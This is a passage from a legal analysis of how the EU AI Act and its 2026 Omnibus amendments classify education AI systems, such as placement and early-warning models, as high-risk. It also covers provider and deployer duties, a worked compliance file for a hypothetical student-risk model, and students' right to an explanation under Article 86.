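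A system is also not high-risk merely because no human is involved. On the Commission's reading, the system that sends automatic messages at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya falls outside the listed uses if those messages only offer help. Software that recommends a slower programme to a student's adviser is high-risk even if the adviser studies every file closely.

#### Admission, assignment and level

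Point 3(a) concerns access, admission and assignment to institutions, and does not mention courses or scholarships. The Commission nevertheless reads it to include placement in a particular course, programme or "learning pathway" within an institution, arguing that the result directly affects the student's ability to study there. It also includes software that decides eligibility for scholarships, because financial help can determine whether somebody can enrol.

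This broad reading matters little for course placement, because point 3(c) already covers much of it. The Commission divides that use into progression within a learning path, such as moving up to a harder course, and readiness to start a programme, which institutions often assess with placement tests. It considers these systems high-risk even though teachers can override their recommendations, because a poorly designed one could misclassify students and harm their long-term prospects.

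The Commission's draft guidelines classify as high-risk a system that takes account of special needs and recommends, for example, that a student with dyslexia receive extra support in reading and writing. If every recommendation of extra support concerned the "appropriate level of education", early-warning models that flag students for tutoring would be high-risk too. That reading goes beyond the Act's text, since an hour with a tutor does not change the level at which a student studies. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission places a learning companion for students with dyslexia or ADHD outside point 3(b), partly because it supports them without determining grades. In the final guidelines, the Commission should explain why it treats the two examples differently.

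#### Cheating in exams

Point 3(d) covers only monitoring during a test, which the Commission understands as a controlled situation that leads to a grade. It does not cover software that compares submitted essays with a database, or a camera system that alerts staff to bullying in a corridor, although the camera system might be high-risk as biometric identification.

A learning analytics platform could still fall under point 3(d) because of an added function. If the vendor of the example model offered to analyse platform activity during online exams and report unusual patterns as possible cheating, that function would be high-risk, even though counting active days over a fortnight is not.

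### Does point 3(b) cover support during a course?

Most disagreement about learning analytics concerns point 3(b). The European Commission defines evaluating learning outcomes as appraising knowledge, skills and competences against relevant standards. It distinguishes formative assessment from summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification or closes a unit of study. In its view, point 3(b) covers only systems that evaluate students towards a final decision on the basis of summative assessment.

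The Commission therefore places three kinds of system outside the category: adaptive learning software that adjusts the difficulty of material, tutoring systems that give personalised feedback, and "learning analytics platforms that track student engagement and progress" and give teachers insights. An early-warning dashboard closely fits the last description.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on how teachers use its output. The draft describes a learning assistant that reports on each student's strengths and weaknesses at the end of every unit. Its feedback is formative, but the Commission treats it as high-risk because teachers also use the reports when they decide grades at the end of the term. A dashboard could also become high-risk if lecturers were told to consult it when marking.

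#### A course tool at Duisburg-Essen

In *Autonomous LLM-generated Feedback for Student Exercises in Introductory Software Engineering Courses*, Metzger (2026) describes NAILA, a tool at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany. It uses a Google language model to compare students' exercise answers with the teacher's solutions, and returns comments and points. The exercises are voluntary, and 314 of the 843 active students (37%) used the tool at least once.

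A month before the Commission's draft, Metzger wrote that AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes are generally high-risk, "even for formative or voluntary exercises". He gives no argument for this, and the paper is mainly an empirical study of the tool. He lists measures taken in response, such as telling students about the AI in advance, testing its answers and instructing it to ignore grammar and spelling.

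Under the draft, NAILA would fall outside the category because its points do not count towards the exam. It would fall inside if the course later turned them into bonus marks. On Metzger's reading, by contrast, a university whose lecturer writes a small tool like this for one course would become the provider of a high-risk system.

#### The words "to steer the learning process"

The text of the Act supports Metzger's view more than he claims. Point 3(b) covers the evaluation of learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". Adaptive software that marks an answer and then chooses an easier or harder task clearly steers learning. The European Commission omits the steering clause both times it restates point 3(b). It does mention steering as a purpose of evaluation, with remedial modules and adaptive resources as examples, but two paragraphs later it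 limits the category to summative assessment.

Recital 56 offers some support for the Commission's approach. It justifies the education category by the power of such systems to determine the course of a person's education and career, and a practice exercise rarely has that power. The approach also leaves the steering words with some meaning, since the Commission notes that a summative result can steer a student's later learning. An end-of-year test that sends a student to a remedial class would be an example.

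However, the legislature wrote "including when", which normally extends a rule or clarifies its scope. A summative test would be covered without those words. A recital can help to interpret the words but cannot delete them. Some steering during a course also has serious effects. If software automatically gave struggling pupils easier exercises every week for a year, they might never meet the material they needed for the final exam, even though no single decision about them was summative.

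The Commission's result is reasonable for low-stakes feedback, but its distinction is too blunt for systems that control what a student gets to learn. For those systems, a court could well follow the text of the Act instead. A vendor of adaptive software therefore takes a risk if it relies only on the label "formative".

The example model's tutor dashboard probably falls outside point 3(b), even on the wider reading. The model forecasts whether a student will pass. It does not appraise what the student has learned against a standard, because active days and missed assignments are behaviour and the school grade is an old result. This conclusion would change if the developer added weekly quiz marks as a fourth input and let the platform assign compulsory remedial modules to every student scoring above 0.6.

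### The exemptions, and what profiling does to them

A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk category under Article 6(3). The provider has to show that the system is intended for at least one of these purposes:

- to perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by the grade level applied for
- to improve the result of a completed human activity, such as checking the wording of an exam that a teacher has written
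- to detect patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as a teacher's unusually low marks for one group, without replacing the human assessment
- to perform a preparatory task, such as indexing or translating the documents in an application

None of these tasks materially influences the decision. The European Commission interprets them narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. In its view, software that scores or ranks data is not performing a narrow procedural task, and a specific evaluation of a case is not preparatory, even if a person then makes the decision. A risk score would therefore qualify for neither exception.

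Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, and producing a risk score meets it.

#### Profiling alone does not make a system high-risk

Profiling students does not by itself make an early-warning model high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a system that profiles people cannot be exempted from high-risk status, but it needs an exemption only if Annex III lists its purpose. A dashboard used only for offering help can therefore profile students without being high-risk, provided that it falls outside point 3 of Annex III.

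Paragraph 215 of the draft can be misunderstood in the same way. It concerns systems "falling within the use cases" of point 3, so it applies only after the provider has found a listed use. The Commission then observes that education systems will often analyse or predict aspects of a person's academic path, and should in that case always be high-risk. Read alone, that observation could describe any predictive model.

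Software that does not profile anyone can have a listed use and still qualify for an exemption. Under this rule, predictive student models cannot, so all of the high-risk requirements apply to them if their purpose is on the list, and none apply if it is not. This is why the meaning of "steer the learning process" matters so much to vendors.

#### Uneven examples

The Commission does not apply the profiling rule consistently in its own education examples. It treats a system that allocates pupils to schools by address, catchment area, available places and siblings as profiling, but does not explain which personal aspect the system evaluates. Elsewhere it accepts that simply classifying people by characteristics such as age is not necessarily profiling.

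In another example, by contrast, a human supervisor suspects a student of cheating in an online test, and software analyses the student's typing and mouse movements and reports that they are consistent with cheating. The Commission exempts this system because it only improves the result of a completed human activity. But the software evaluates one person's behaviour from that person's data, which looks like profiling, and the supervisor's assessment can hardly be complete if the report is meant to confirm or refute it. An exam-software vendor would be unwise to rely on this example before the final version appears.

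The draft also exempts a grade calculator that averages marks using weights the institution has set. Like the example model, the calculator adds up weighted numbers about one student, but it only summarises teachers' existing judgements, while the model predicts something no teacher has judged.

#### Who checks the classification?

The provider classifies its own system, and market surveillance authorities can check the classification afterwards. In *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024), Sandra Wachter criticises the Act's heavy reliance on self-certification and its far-reaching exceptions.

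Her criticism applies especially to education. A provider that claims an exemption under Article 6(3) must document its assessment, which an authority can request, but a provider that considers its product outside the list altogether has no such duty. If a vendor wrongly describes a placement tool as "insights for teachers", an authority may have no file to examine, and a student is unlikely to discover the mistake. The Commission's narrow reading of point 3(b) leaves more products outside the list. The best reason for that reading is that it spares many small, harmless tools a heavy set of duties.

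Before signing a contract, a university can reduce the problem by asking the vendor for a short written explanation of why the product is or is not high-risk. The university should compare the answer with the sales material and with how its own departments plan to use the scores.

### Five uses of the example model

The uses below differ only in the purpose that the provider has given the system.

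| Intended purpose | Listed use | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Tutors see the scores and offer help | None, on the Commission's reading | No |
| The score counts towards the final grade | 3(b) | Yes |
| The score helps to place students in a faster or slower programme | 3(c), and 3(a) on the Commission's reading | Yes |
| The score decides who is eligible for a scholarship | 3(a), on the Commission's reading | Yes, if the scholarship affects access |
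| The university reports figures for whole cohorts | None | No |

**Tutor dashboard.** The main uncertainty again concerns scarce support, such as the 30 places in paid tutoring. Allocating them by score does not clearly fall within point 3, because it does not admit students to a course, grade them or set their level of study. The Commission could include it by extending what it says about extra support for students with dyslexia, but it would then be hard to exclude ordinary dashboards. Article 22 of the GDPR may still protect a student who is not given a place.

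Suppose a lecturer converts each student's predicted chance of passing into a mark out of 100 and counts it as 10% of the final grade. The flagged student would receive 38 marks and the classmate with ten active days 92, a gap of 5.4 points in the final grade. That gap would not reflect what either had learned on the course. Using the score as a mark makes it an evaluation of learning outcomes, so the university could not argue that it is only a forecast. The classification would be the same even if the lecturer could adjust the result.

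**Course placement** is the clearest of the high-risk cases, because a slower programme changes the level or pace of a student's education, and the system is high-risk under both readings of point 3(a). The adviser who follows 97 flags out of 100 may or may not be making automated decisions under the GDPR, but the system would be high-risk under the AI Act even if the adviser rejected half of the flags.

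The Commission's example on scholarship eligibility concerns software that assesses income, expenses and family size. A scholarship for students with a low predicted risk of failing would use different data, but the Commission's reason would still apply if students could not afford to enrol without the money. That reason is much weaker for a €200 prize for students already enrolled. For grants from public funds, the provider should also check point 5(a) of Annex III, which covers eligibility for essential public benefits.

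A cohort report that 40 of the 300 students on a course are above the cut-off does not determine anything about an individual student. The draft's example of trend analysis supports treating such reports as not high-risk, but their purpose must be limited to statistics in practice. A product that also lets staff open each student's record for placement decisions is high-risk. If the university ranked lecturers by the share of their students at risk and used the ranking in appraisals, the system would evaluate workers' performance, which Annex III lists as high-risk under employment.

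## What must vendors and institutions document for a high-risk education system?

The provider of a high-risk education system must write a technical file and instructions for use, declare that the system complies with the AI Act, and register it in an EU database. The deployer must follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs and tell students that it is using the system on them. A public university must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first use. These duties apply from 2 December 2027, although some systems already in use by then have more time to comply or are exempt.

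A university that builds its own tool, or starts using a support tool for placement, has the duties of both provider and deployer.

### What goes into the provider's file

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set the requirements for the system itself. The provider must meet each one and document how it did so.

| Article | What the provider has to do | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Find, reduce and retest risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | Risk register with measures and test results |
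| 10, data governance | Use relevant, representative data with as few errors as possible, and look for bias | Account of where the data came from, how staff prepared them and what is missing |
| 11, technical documentation | Write the file before release and keep it up to date | Technical file with the contents listed in Annex IV |
| 12, logs | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Log specification and the logs themselves |
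| 13, transparency | Give deployers what they need to interpret the output | Instructions for use |
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Description of the oversight measures |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, reliability and security | Test reports, with the accuracy figures repeated in the instructions |

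Under Article 9, the provider must consider foreseeable misuse, such as a department using level recommendations to choose students for work placements. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. It must set its metrics and thresholds before testing so that it cannot choose them to fit the results. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum gap between groups of students. The provider decides which remaining risks are acceptable and may have to defend that decision to an authority.

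Article 10 of the AI Act overlaps with the GDPR. The provider has to record why any personal data in the training set was originally collected. A university needs the same information to check whether reusing teaching data is compatible with the original purpose. The data must also suit the setting where the system will be used. A model trained at a distance-learning university might not work at a campus university, where a student's absence from the online platform means less.

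Annex IV lists nine items: a general description of the system; an account of how the provider developed it; its workings and limits; the choice of performance metrics; the risk management system; changes made over time; the standards applied; the declaration of conformity; and the plan for monitoring the system after release. The development account takes the most work, because the provider must explain the main design choices and trade-offs and include dated, signed test reports. For the example model, the provider would have to explain why the cut-off is 0.6 rather than 0.5.

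A university that buys a product mainly sees its instructions for use. Article 13 of the AI Act requires these to state the system's overall accuracy and, where appropriate, its accuracy for specific groups. They must also describe the circumstances in which the system is likely to go wrong.

### Assessment, registration and monitoring

The provider also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data handling and incident reporting, and a list of who is responsible for what. Under recital 81, public authorities that build systems for their own use may adopt one set up at national or regional level, so several public universities could share one.

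For the education uses on the high-risk list, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without prior review by an outside body. It checks its procedures and technical file against the Act, signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. The provider must keep the file for ten years and repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Changes it planned and described in the original assessment, such as retraining every summer on the same three inputs, normally do not count as substantial.

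The provider then registers the system in a public EU database. The entry includes the instructions for use and a short description of the system's inputs and how it works, so a student can look up a placement tool without asking the university. After release, the provider collects data on the system's performance and reports serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so the provider could have to report that a model systematically sent disabled students to a lower level.

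The AI Omnibus left Articles 9 and 12 to 15 unchanged. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes elsewhere, several of which help smaller firms. Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly above that size, may submit the technical documentation on a simplified form that the Commission must draw up. The form will help many education vendors but few universities that build their own tools, because most are too large or under public control.

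### What the deployer has to do

Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces Articles 16 and 25 to 27 as amended in July 2026. Article 26 contains most of the deployer's duties.

| Duty under Article 26 | What it means for course placement |
|---|---|
| Follow the instructions for use | Do not use the recommendations for another purpose, such as scholarships |
| Assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support | Train the advisers, and give them time to read each file |
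| Ensure that input data under the deployer's control are relevant and representative | Import assignment extensions before every run |
| Monitor the system, and suspend it if it presents a risk | Compare recommendations with results every year |
| Keep the logs under the deployer's control for at least six months | Keep them after the course has ended, if necessary |
| Tell people that the system is used on them | Add a sentence to the privacy notice and tell students before the run |

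The duty on input data puts much of the responsibility on the university, which runs the platform and can correct errors the vendor cannot see, such as an unrecorded deadline extension.

Deployers that are public authorities must also register their use of the system and include summaries of the FRIA and DPIA. They may not use a system that its provider has not registered. National law determines whether a university is a public authority.

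The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs can conflict with the deletion periods in a university's GDPR record. If a university promises to delete scores when a four-month course ends, and the logs contain those scores, deleting them on time would break Article 26 of the AI Act. Article 26 allows exceptions where data protection law provides otherwise, but the GDPR sets no shorter fixed period. The sensible solution is to keep the logs for six months, restrict access to the people who check the system, and state the period in the privacy notice.

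Telling students about the system is a separate duty from explaining an individual decision, which Article 86 covers.

### How a university becomes a provider

A university that builds a tool and puts it into service under its own name is a provider from the start. Under Article 25, an organisation that only bought a system can also become the provider, in three ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
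- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these is the main risk for universities. If a university buys the example model to decide which students to call and then uses the scores to assign course levels, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The rule also covers general-purpose systems, so the same could happen if an advising office regularly gave student records to a chatbot and asked which level each student should take.

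The original vendor stops being the provider of that system but must cooperate with the new provider. The Omnibus specified that this cooperation includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. It also made failure to cooperate punishable by a fine. These duties do not apply if the vendor clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

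If a contract says "for student support only" and a university ignores it, the university would therefore have to write a technical file for a model whose training data it has never seen, and the vendor could refuse to help. In practice, the university could not comply, so it should negotiate with the vendor before changing the system's purpose.

A university that builds a system from bought components needs a written agreement with the suppliers about the information and access they will provide. It does not need one for free and open-source components, such as the software libraries commonly used to train a logistic regression.

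### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) from deployers that are bodies governed by public law and from private entities that provide public services. Recital 96 mentions education among those services, so a private university probably must carry out a FRIA as well. It is less clear whether a company that sells evening courses must do so. A vendor does not have to carry out a FRIA just because it developed the system.

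The deployer writes the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first use and updates it when something relevant changes. It notifies the market surveillance authority of the results using a template from the AI Office, the Commission department that helps to enforce the Act. In similar cases, the deployer may reuse an earlier assessment.

Much of the FRIA overlaps with the DPIA. Since the Omnibus, the deployer may refer to the relevant parts of its DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. The following table uses the example placement model.

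| Content required by Article 27 | Already in a good DPIA? | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Process in which the system is used | Yes | Advisers meet first-year students in week seven to decide their level |
| Period and frequency of use | Mostly | One run a year, for about 300 students |
| People and groups affected | Mostly | First-year students, especially disabled students and those who work or study offline |
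| Specific risks of harm | Partly | An unnecessary extra semester costs a student time, fees and possibly a grant |
| Human oversight | Partly | Two trained advisers, each able to depart from a recommendation |
| Measures if harm occurs, including governance and complaints | Often not | A student can ask for a second adviser and return to the standard level until week nine |

The DPIA for the tutor dashboard would not be enough, because it treated use of the scores for selection as a risk to prevent, and placement is a form of selection. The university would have to reassess whether the processing is necessary and what harm it could do before referring to the DPIA in the FRIA.

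### A worked file for the example model

In the file below, a hypothetical university trained the example model on data from past students and arrived at the same four numbers. This assumption brings the model under the AI Act. The university uses the model to recommend either the standard level or the foundation level, which takes one semester longer, and an adviser decides. The university is both provider and deployer. All figures are illustrative.

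| Entry | Sample text |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Recommends a course level for first-year students in week seven. Not for grades, admission or scholarships. |
| Inputs and logic | Active days in the last 14, missed assignments, and school grade relative to the cohort. Logistic regression, with foundation level recommended above 0.6. |
| Training cohort | 900 students from three cohorts who took the standard level, with records as they stood in week six. The university left out one cohort that studied entirely online. |
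| Original purpose of the data | Teaching (platform activity and assignments) and admission (school grade). |
| Test cohort | 600 students from the two following cohorts, none of whom were in the training data. |
| Overall accuracy | The model flagged 80 of the 600. Of these, 56 failed and 24 passed. It missed 64 of the 120 students who failed. |
| Planned changes | Retraining every summer with the same inputs. A new input requires a new conformity assessment. |

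The Act requires an assessment of specific groups as well as overall figures. The university splits the test results by disability, using the records it holds for students who asked for adjustments.

| Students in the test | Passed | Wrongly flagged | Failed | Missed by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability on record (60) | 45 | 6 (13%) | 15 | 7 (47%) |
| No disability on record (540) | 435 | 18 (4%) | 105 | 57 (54%) |
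| All (600) | 480 | 24 (5%) | 120 | 64 (53%) |

Disabled students who would have passed are about three times as likely as others to get a recommendation for the lower level. This has little effect on the overall rate of 5%, because disabled students make up only a tenth of the cohort. With 45 students, the estimate is rough. The true rate for disabled students could plausibly be anywhere between 6% and 26%, so the university should repeat the check each year.

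The university should also look for the cause. Suppose four of the six wrongly flagged students had extensions that nobody had entered in the platform. Importing extensions would remove those four flags and lower the rate to 2 in 45, or 4%, the same as for other students. The university would still have to rerun the whole test, because the import might also remove flags from students who went on to fail. The file should include the results of both the original test and the rerun.

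The entry for known limits could read as follows:

- Active days are too low for students who work offline or share an account.
- Missed assignments are too high if staff have not entered an extension.
- The model cannot score students whose school certificates do not convert to the local grading scale. Advisers decide these cases without it.
- If a lecturer changes the number of assignments, the scores are unreliable until the model has been retrained.
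- The model predicts failure at the standard level. Nobody has tested whether the foundation level helps the students it flags.

The last limit matters most for placement. All the students in the training data took the standard level, so the data don't show how they would have done at the other one. A student with a score of 0.62 might fail at either level, for example because of a full-time job. The university could therefore predict accurately who is at risk and still place students badly. To find out whether its placements help, it would have to compare similar students at the two levels, ideally by assigning borderline cases at random.

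The oversight instructions for advisers could be:

1. Read the student's file before opening the score.
2. Check for extensions, illness and offline study, and ask the student about them.
3. Choose either level. You do not need permission to depart from the recommendation.
4. Write one sentence of reasons in every case, including when you agree.
5. If the model flags more than 60 of the 300 students, do not use the results, and tell the analytics office.

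Advisers also have to give reasons when they agree with a recommendation, because otherwise departing from it would take more work than following it. The stop rule in the last instruction has a threshold 50% above the usual 40 flags, and would catch a failed data import that made everyone look inactive. These reasons for the instructions don't establish whether they work.

A log entry for the flagged student might look like this.

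| Field | Sample value |
|---|---|
| Time of run and model version | Week seven, Monday 06:00, version 1.2 |
| Student code | 0417 |
| Inputs | 4 active days, 2 missed assignments, grade −1 |
| Last import of extensions | Monday 05:45 |
| Score, cut-off and recommendation | 0.62, 0.60, foundation level |
| Adviser code, and time the adviser opened the score | 09, Tuesday 10:14 |
| Decision and reason | Standard level. An extension for the second assignment reached us on Monday afternoon. |

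Article 12 does not clearly require the last two fields, because it concerns events in the system. The university still needs them to monitor the system under Article 26 and to show under the GDPR that advisers actually make the decisions. These entries could also help the university answer the student's questions months later.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules for education were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before that date. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final text made mainly technical changes to the agreement the institutions had negotiated.

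| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, and the AI literacy duty in its original form |
| 27 July 2026 | New literacy duty, and wider permission to use sensitive data for bias checks |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance and template for monitoring after release |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for education systems |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

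The Omnibus postponed the classification rules, the requirements for the system and the duties of providers and deployers. The separate articles on conformity assessment and registration still apply from their original date, but they have little effect until the classification rules apply.

Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to systems already on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. Recital 39 applies this rule to the type and model of the system, so a vendor that sold a placement tool to one university in 2026 could sell the same unchanged tool to others in 2029 without a conformity assessment. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A private university could keep using an unchanged system indefinitely.

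The Act does not say exactly which changes are significant, but Recital 177 equates them with substantial modifications. Retraining the example model on a new cohort with the same inputs would probably not be significant, but adding quiz marks or switching to gradient boosting probably would. A university that used a dashboard only for support before the deadline and in 2028 started using it for placement would also probably lose the benefit of the rule, because it would be putting a system with a new purpose into service.

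The rule gives an institution a reason to leave an old model alone, even though the model needs maintenance as courses and cohorts change. The GDPR, including its accuracy principle and DPIA requirement, still applies to old systems, but it does not require a technical file or registration.

### Registration, AI literacy and sensitive data

The Commission originally proposed more far-reaching changes. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the proposal's general aim of solving practical problems with the Act. Mondaq's *EDPB, EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation* summarises three of their requests, which the legislature met to different degrees.

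| Subject | Commission proposal | Authorities' request | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering listed systems that the provider considers exempt | Abolish | Keep | Kept, with less information |
| AI literacy | Governments encourage it | Keep a duty on organisations | Duty to support literacy, with no guaranteed level |
| Sensitive data for bias checks | More organisations may use them where necessary | Keep the test of strict necessity | More organisations may use them, where strictly necessary |

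Providers of exempted systems still have to register them, but they no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons or list the member states where the system is available. A student can therefore see the ground on which a provider claims an exemption, but not why the provider thinks it applies. Since predictive student models cannot use the exemption, this rule mainly concerns tools such as grade calculators. A dashboard that falls outside the high-risk list does not have to be registered.

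The literacy duty applies to all AI systems, including dashboards that are not high-risk. The original Article 4 required measures to ensure, as far as possible, a sufficient level of AI literacy. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development" of staff literacy, taking account of what staff already know and the people they use the system on. For tutors who use the example model, an hour of training on false alarms and unrecorded extensions would be sensible, and the university should record who attended. Article 26 also sets a stricter requirement of competence and training for advisers who oversee a high-risk system.

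The change on sensitive data makes it easier for a university to check for unfair errors against disabled students. The original Act let only providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data for this purpose. The new Article 4a extends the permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. It has strict conditions:

- No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job.
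- The organisation pseudonymises and secures the data, and documents who has access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- The record of processing explains why the data were strictly necessary.

Article 4a bans sharing the data with "other parties" but does not define the term, so a university would be taking a risk if it sent its disability records to the vendor, even if the vendor is its processor. It can run the comparison itself and send the vendor only the resulting table. Checks on gender and age do not need the Article 4a exception because these are not special categories of data. The article permits checks but does not require the university to run them for a system that is not high-risk.

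### Standards and joint guidelines

Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards for the AI Act, but the work is late. A draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025. In July 2026, the recitals of the Omnibus still gave the delayed standards as a main reason for the postponement.

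Education providers can assess their own systems without standards, but they have to justify their methods themselves. The Commission may adopt common specifications, which have a similar effect to standards. Standards and specifications can define how to measure a false alarm rate, but they are unlikely to resolve the hardest question in the worked file. Somebody still has to decide whether a rate of 13% for disabled students and 4% for others is acceptable.

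Guidance on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together is also late. *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, a set of conference slides, traces the work to an EDPB statement of December 2024 that called for clarification. The EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting* later announced joint guidelines with the Commission's AI Office. *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year* (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025) reported in November that the EDPS expected them in early 2026. By the time of the joint opinion in January 2026, the target was later in the year. *A view from Brussels* (IAPP, 2026), published in June by an association of privacy professionals, described a final version by the end of 2026 as still possible. The Commission and the EDPB did not appear to have published even a draft by early December.

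The guidelines should cover topics that include transparency and risk assessment. Universities most need to know how long they may keep logs that contain students' data, and whether an adviser's oversight that meets the AI Act's requirements also counts as meaningful human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR. Until the guidelines appear, it is safer to assume that each law has its own test for the adviser's role.

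### Cost and protection

The case for lighter rules is partly about timing. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, late standards and delays in setting up national authorities made the burden heavier than expected, and keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification. This is a fair point, because a vendor that wrote its documentation in 2025 would have had to guess what a standard would require and might have had to redo it.

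The other complaint is about duplication. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) lists impact assessments, human oversight, transparency and traceability among the overlaps between the GDPR and the AI Act, and notes some inconsistencies. A university that uses the placement model needs both a DPIA and a FRIA, and may have to deal with two authorities. The Omnibus allows the assessments to cross-reference each other, which reduces the writing without lowering the standard, so this is the easiest of the changes to defend.

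*114th Plenary meeting* (2026), the EDPB's announcement of the joint opinion, accepted the need to deal with practical difficulties but warned that simplification must not reduce the protection of fundamental rights. The worked file supports the warning, because the university could not know that its model treated disabled students worse until it split its results by group. The postponement lets providers skip that check under the AI Act for another 16 months. Late standards can justify a later start, but not a permanent exemption for an unchanged system at a private university. The original Act already exempted older systems in this way, and the postponement extends the exemption to every system that enters service in those 16 months.

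Data protection authorities can examine documentation in the meantime. Ireland's Data Protection Commission published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which draws on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025 and has a chapter on good documentation and common pitfalls.

A vendor can spread the cost of one technical file over a hundred universities, but a university that builds a model for a single course of 300 students must pay for the whole file and the quality management system itself. Such a university might reasonably use a placement test marked by its own staff, which needs no technical file under the AI Act and measures what students know.

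## What does the AI Act's own right to explanation add?

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a student ask for an explanation when a university uses a high-risk system's output to make a serious decision about them, even if a person made the final choice. This is its main addition to the GDPR, whose clearest duty to explain covers only automated decisions. For example, a student could use Article 86 if a panel placed them at a lower level after looking at a risk score, but probably not if a tutor saw the same score on a support dashboard, because the dashboard is not high-risk.

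The European Parliament had the right to explanation added to the Act, as the Commission's original proposal did not include it. Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) examine the article in detail in *Enlightenment 4.0*, a report for Austria's social affairs ministry. They note that it is the only right in the Act that an affected person can enforce directly against a deployer.

### Who can ask, and about which decisions

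The right covers decisions that a deployer makes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. It excludes only one listed area, critical infrastructure, so it covers all four education uses. For example, applicants can ask for an explanation if an admissions office rejects them after software has ranked the applications. Students can also ask for one if an exam board punishes them for cheating that surveillance software reported.

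Article 86 leaves unclear how much a decision must depend on the system's output. Recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, and some commentators doubt that the article covers a decision that the system only helped to prepare. Hospes and colleagues reply that a recital cannot override the article it explains, and they consider it enough that the output significantly influenced the result.

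Their view also fits the two laws together better. Since the SCHUFA judgment, a score on which a decision-maker draws strongly may already be an automated decision under the GDPR. If Article 86 covered only decisions that rest mainly on a score, it would apply to nearly the same cases. Article 86(3) would then exclude most of them, because it limits Article 86 to cases where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation.

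The decision must also have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way, as under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 86 adds that the person must consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Education is a fundamental right in the EU, so a student who has to study for an extra semester has a good argument. The words "they consider" make the student's own view relevant, although a court would probably ask whether that view was reasonable.

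Purely financial harm is less certain to qualify. The Parliament's draft included harm to "socio-economic well-being", which the final text omits. A student who loses the scholarship that pays for a degree can still invoke the right to education, but a student who misses a €200 prize would find that difficult.

The student has to ask the deployer, which is normally the university. It is less clear whom to ask if a company runs the system and sells universities a score for each applicant. Hospes and colleagues consider a credit agency in that position and think a person can probably ask the agency. In admissions, the company could then explain the score, but only the university could explain the rejection.

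### What the explanation must contain

The university must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the AI system played and of the "main elements" of the decision.

The system's role is the easier part of the explanation. According to Hospes and colleagues, the deployer should explain at what stage and for what purpose staff used the system, how far it determined the result, how free staff were to depart from its output, and whether they did. The GDPR does not expressly require these details.

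The Act does not define "main elements". The Parliament's draft referred to the "main parameters" of the decision and the "related input data". The final text uses the broader word "elements" but drops the input data. Hospes and colleagues argue that a university must still disclose the data, because recital 171 requires an explanation that helps people exercise their rights, and a student cannot dispute data without knowing what they are. They also think the explanation should include the weight of each factor. Philipp Hacker, a legal scholar whom they cite, would include a weight only where it is one of the main elements. The flagged student's two missed assignments would count as main elements on either view, since they raised the score most.

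It is also unsettled whether the main elements include the reasons of the people involved. The better reading is that they do, so the university must give those reasons and the panel must record them at the time. Article 86 requires an explanation of "the decision taken", which is the deployer's decision, and mentions the system's role separately. If a panel relied chiefly on a failed writing test, a letter about active days and missed assignments would mislead the student. A university could still argue that the Act regulates AI systems and that national administrative law governs how a panel justifies itself.

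The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, similarly argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people must be able to use the explanation to challenge a decision effectively.

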